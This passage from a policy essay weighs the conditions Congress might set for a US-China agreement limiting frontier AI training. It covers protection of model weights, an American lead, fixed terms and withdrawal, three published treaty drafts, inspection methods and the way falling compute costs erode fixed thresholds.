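> Illustration: "No agreement should transfer the weights, training code or training data of an American model to another government."

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. AI companies and legislators who worry about Chinese copying would support a clause protecting the weights. Liccardo and Kiley put similar restrictions on the expert discussions in their bill. The clause would make approval easier, and it would not rule out a deal by itself, because China also has secrets to protect.

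A ban that uses the word "transfer" would still let an inspector look at a training run in the developer's own building, as long as the inspector took no copy. If Congress wrote "give access to" instead, Chinese inspectors could not look at all. China would then presumably keep American inspectors away from its own models, leaving the United States with a weaker agreement.

Each country could instead test only the models developed on its own territory and accept the other countries' results. Scholefield and colleagues report that tests requiring deep access to a model may be possible only under this arrangement. The weights of American models would then stay with American testers, but the United States would have to trust China's tests.

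### An American lead

> Illustration: "Any agreement must leave the United States ahead of China in frontier AI."

In their resolution, Coons and Cotton have already asked for American dominance. Trump shares that aim. He told the United Nations in September that he would not curb AI because it was critical to American technological superiority, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek article relaying American reporting.

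The sentence is harmless as a statement of national policy, but making it a condition for signing would probably rule out any serious limit on training, because China would have to agree to stay in second place. A resolution could still demand both a U.S. lead and equal limits, although the two conflict. In 1997, 95 senators voted for the same text even though they disagreed about what it meant.

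America's lead over China in AI is too short for a president to guarantee. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

Congress could get part of what it wants by protecting one source of the lead, as it protected missile defence in 2009. It could require, for example, that the agreement leave American export controls on AI chips alone. China would dislike this but could still sign, as Russia did in 2010. However, the president could no longer offer chips to China in exchange for better terms.

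### A fixed term and a way out

> Illustration: "The agreement should end after five years unless Congress approves an extension, and either country may leave earlier on four months' notice."

Senators who are unsure how dangerous AI is could vote for this clause more easily than for a permanent limit. Companies would know when the restrictions might end, and China would have the same right to leave. The clause would therefore make approval easier and would be unlikely to prevent a deal. It would probably not improve the terms, though, because each government would offer less in exchange for promises that might soon lapse.

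Under the sample, the agreement would end after five years unless Congress passed a law to extend it. This gives opponents a large advantage, because 41 senators could block the law by refusing to end debate. If the agreement instead continued unless Congress passed a law to end it, a president who supported it could veto that law, and 34 senators could sustain the veto. The choice between these two versions, which differ by only a few words, may matter more than whether the term is five years or seven.

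### How three published proposals would fare

Scher and colleagues wrote a complete treaty of 15 articles. Article IV would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, released in December 2024. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approved in writing. Article V covers any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into facilities open to inspection.

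These limits would be equal and start at the same time, but the training ban would take effect before inspectors had the registers. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council had approved the visit by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

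The draft would also worry American companies. To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to give a new technical body's staff supervised access to its code and data. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, and Article XIII denies governments access to models they did not train. But Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments. The drafters would need to explain how the two articles work together before a senator could be sure that American code would not reach China.

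Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would cede the American lead. Companies could keep running their existing models, so they would not lose their advantage at once. But Article VI presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, which is close to the opposite of what the chip bills in Congress would do. The United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines.

Under Article XV, the agreement would have no end date, and few senators would regard its right to leave as usable. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control treaties. But it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or military force.

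The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 is less restrictive. Its safety institutes would set the computing threshold and test models during development, and they could have a model's development paused. The rules would be the same for every member, but the leading companies would probably reach dangerous capabilities first. American developers might then have to stop while Chinese ones were still catching up.

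The treaty would rely on customs and financial records, remote monitoring, inspections and, once further research made them workable, tracking devices in chips. Its listed provisions do not require these methods to work before limits apply. The protection of secrets would depend on which country's institute did the testing. In March 2025, the proposal listed institutes in seven places, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but none in China. The provisions do not specify how long the treaty would last or include a right to withdraw.

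Finke (July 2026) discusses how a computing cap should end, assuming that NATO's members and China have already agreed to one. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

Finke chose four months' notice of withdrawal so that members could respond to a country outside the agreement. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outside country obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a data centre, members that gave notice at once could resume training by the time it was ready. Scher and colleagues want 12 months because they are more worried about the country that leaves. The remaining members would need that time to make sure it could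 not build a dangerous system.

| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits on the same dates | Satisfies | Satisfies on paper | Satisfies |
| Verification before limits | Partly | Partly | Does not specify |
| No transfer of secrets | Probably fails | Depends on who tests | Does not specify |
| American lead | Fails | Probably fails | Aims to keep members ahead of outsiders only |
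| Fixed term and exit | Fails | Has neither | Satisfies |

Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route to their treaty, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. None of the five clauses would prevent this declaration, because it would not limit training.

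### Why Jackson's precedent fits better than Kyoto's

Talks between the two leading AI powers would resemble those Jackson wanted to influence. His demand applied to one rival, which was taking part in the talks and could comply by limiting its own forces. The Byrd–Hagel resolution, by contrast, required commitments from developing countries, which other governments had already promised to exempt. No such promise exists for AI, so Congress could still object to exemptions before negotiators agree on them.

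A worldwide AI treaty that exempted most countries would look more like Kyoto. In 1997, senators feared that factories would move abroad, and American companies might similarly train their models in exempt countries. The exempt countries might also catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that a US-China agreement without wider enforcement would hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up. A computing threshold reduces these problems because the same rule can apply to every country while affecting only those with enough chips to reach it.

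Neither precedent fits AI closely, because American satellites could count Soviet missile silos and governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel use, but an AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The nearest equivalent to a missile silo is a cluster of chips. The same cluster can train a new model or run an old one, so inspectors have to know what it is doing. One possible method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With current techniques, the chips could still run a finished model, but large-scale training would be impractical.

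Private companies build the leading American AI models, which creates an ownership problem more common in climate policy than in arms control. Nixon and Brezhnev could limit missiles that belonged to their governments. Congress passed separate laws to apply the chemical weapons and ozone treaties to American industry, and an AI treaty would probably need such a law too. If the government seized private chips, it might have to compensate the owners.

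### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer needs 1/3^*t* as many operations after *t* years. The table applies that rate to the time between earlier mandates and the signatures that followed.

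| Mandate | Agreement signed | Time between them | Reduction in computing needed at AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd–Humphrey resolution, May 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 10 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Section 1251, October 2009 | New START, April 2010 | 5 months | 1.6 times |
| Byrd–Hagel resolution, July 1997 | Kyoto Protocol, November 1998 | 16 months | 4 times |
| EU directives, November 2022 | AI convention, September 2024 | 21 months | 7 times |
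| Testing law, October 1992 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, September 1996 | 4 years | 80 times |
| Jackson amendment, September 1972 | SALT II, June 1979 | 6 years 9 months | 1,700 times |

Suppose Congress demanded a cap of 10^25 operations and the two governments signed an agreement 16 months later. A company could then obey the cap and still build a model that would have taken about 4 × 10^25 operations when Congress wrote the demand. If the cap stayed the same for a five-year term, the computing needed to build a given model would fall by a further factor of 243.

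A fixed threshold also becomes harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most that could escape registration under their treaty, would need two years to carry out 10^24 operations. After four years of progress at the same rate, those chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days.

The longest entries in the table are not forecasts, because the estimate behind them comes from research published in 2024 and progress may speed up or slow down. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

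Scher and colleagues would try to stop this progress by restricting research as well as training. Members would have to prevent people from publishing or teaching prohibited methods. In the United States, that would raise a free speech question that the courts have not settled even for private discussion of nuclear weapons design. The government sued a magazine over an article on that subject in 1979 but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

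Another option is to keep revising the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revise it once a year or even every couple of months. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Senators would then approve a limit that officials could later change without the Senate's approval.

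The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on protecting the ozone layer, which the US Senate approved 83–0, lets its members tighten existing limits without ratifying the treaty again. Congress could similarly let AI negotiators tighten a threshold but require a new vote to loosen it. Such a rule would stay useful for longer than a fixed number, as would a demand for equal limits or inspections.

### Whether Congress should set terms now

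The case for an early mandate is that it can influence negotiators before they commit to a text. The Senate passed its climate resolution two years after the Berlin Mandate, and the Danish committee often considers a minister's position when the real bargaining is nearly over. A treaty would also need at least 11 Republican votes, and if senators stated their conditions now, the president would know which terms to seek. The best objection is that legislators cannot yet know which limits will matter. That is a strong argument against writing a threshold into a mandate, but a much weaker one against asking for inspections.

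Others would leave the president free to negotiate. He could negotiate over AI together with chips and tariffs, explore offers in private, and respond quickly to an accident. Many likely early steps, such as exchanging test methods, need no vote. But a later president could drop an understanding reached without Congress, and an unwritten one, like the one reported from Shenzhen, is hard to check. An agreement to limit training would probably also need a law, so the president would eventually have to persuade Congress.

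Some legislators may want a mandate that blocks an agreement. If they believe that China would cheat, or that even a short lead could decide the competition, they have reason to set terms China cannot accept. Supporters of stricter rules could also want to block an agreement, if they fear that a weak one would make a stronger one less likely. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that a pause and a ban on superintelligence "can't wait until 2027", and people who share her urgency might have that fear.

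The best reply to both groups is that they can block a treaty but not every agreement. The president could still make political commitments to China without a vote. Like the Clinton administration at Kyoto, he would have little reason to seek the support of legislators whose terms he could not meet. Blocking an agreement would not secure the American lead of about seven months, because Chinese companies would remain free to close it.
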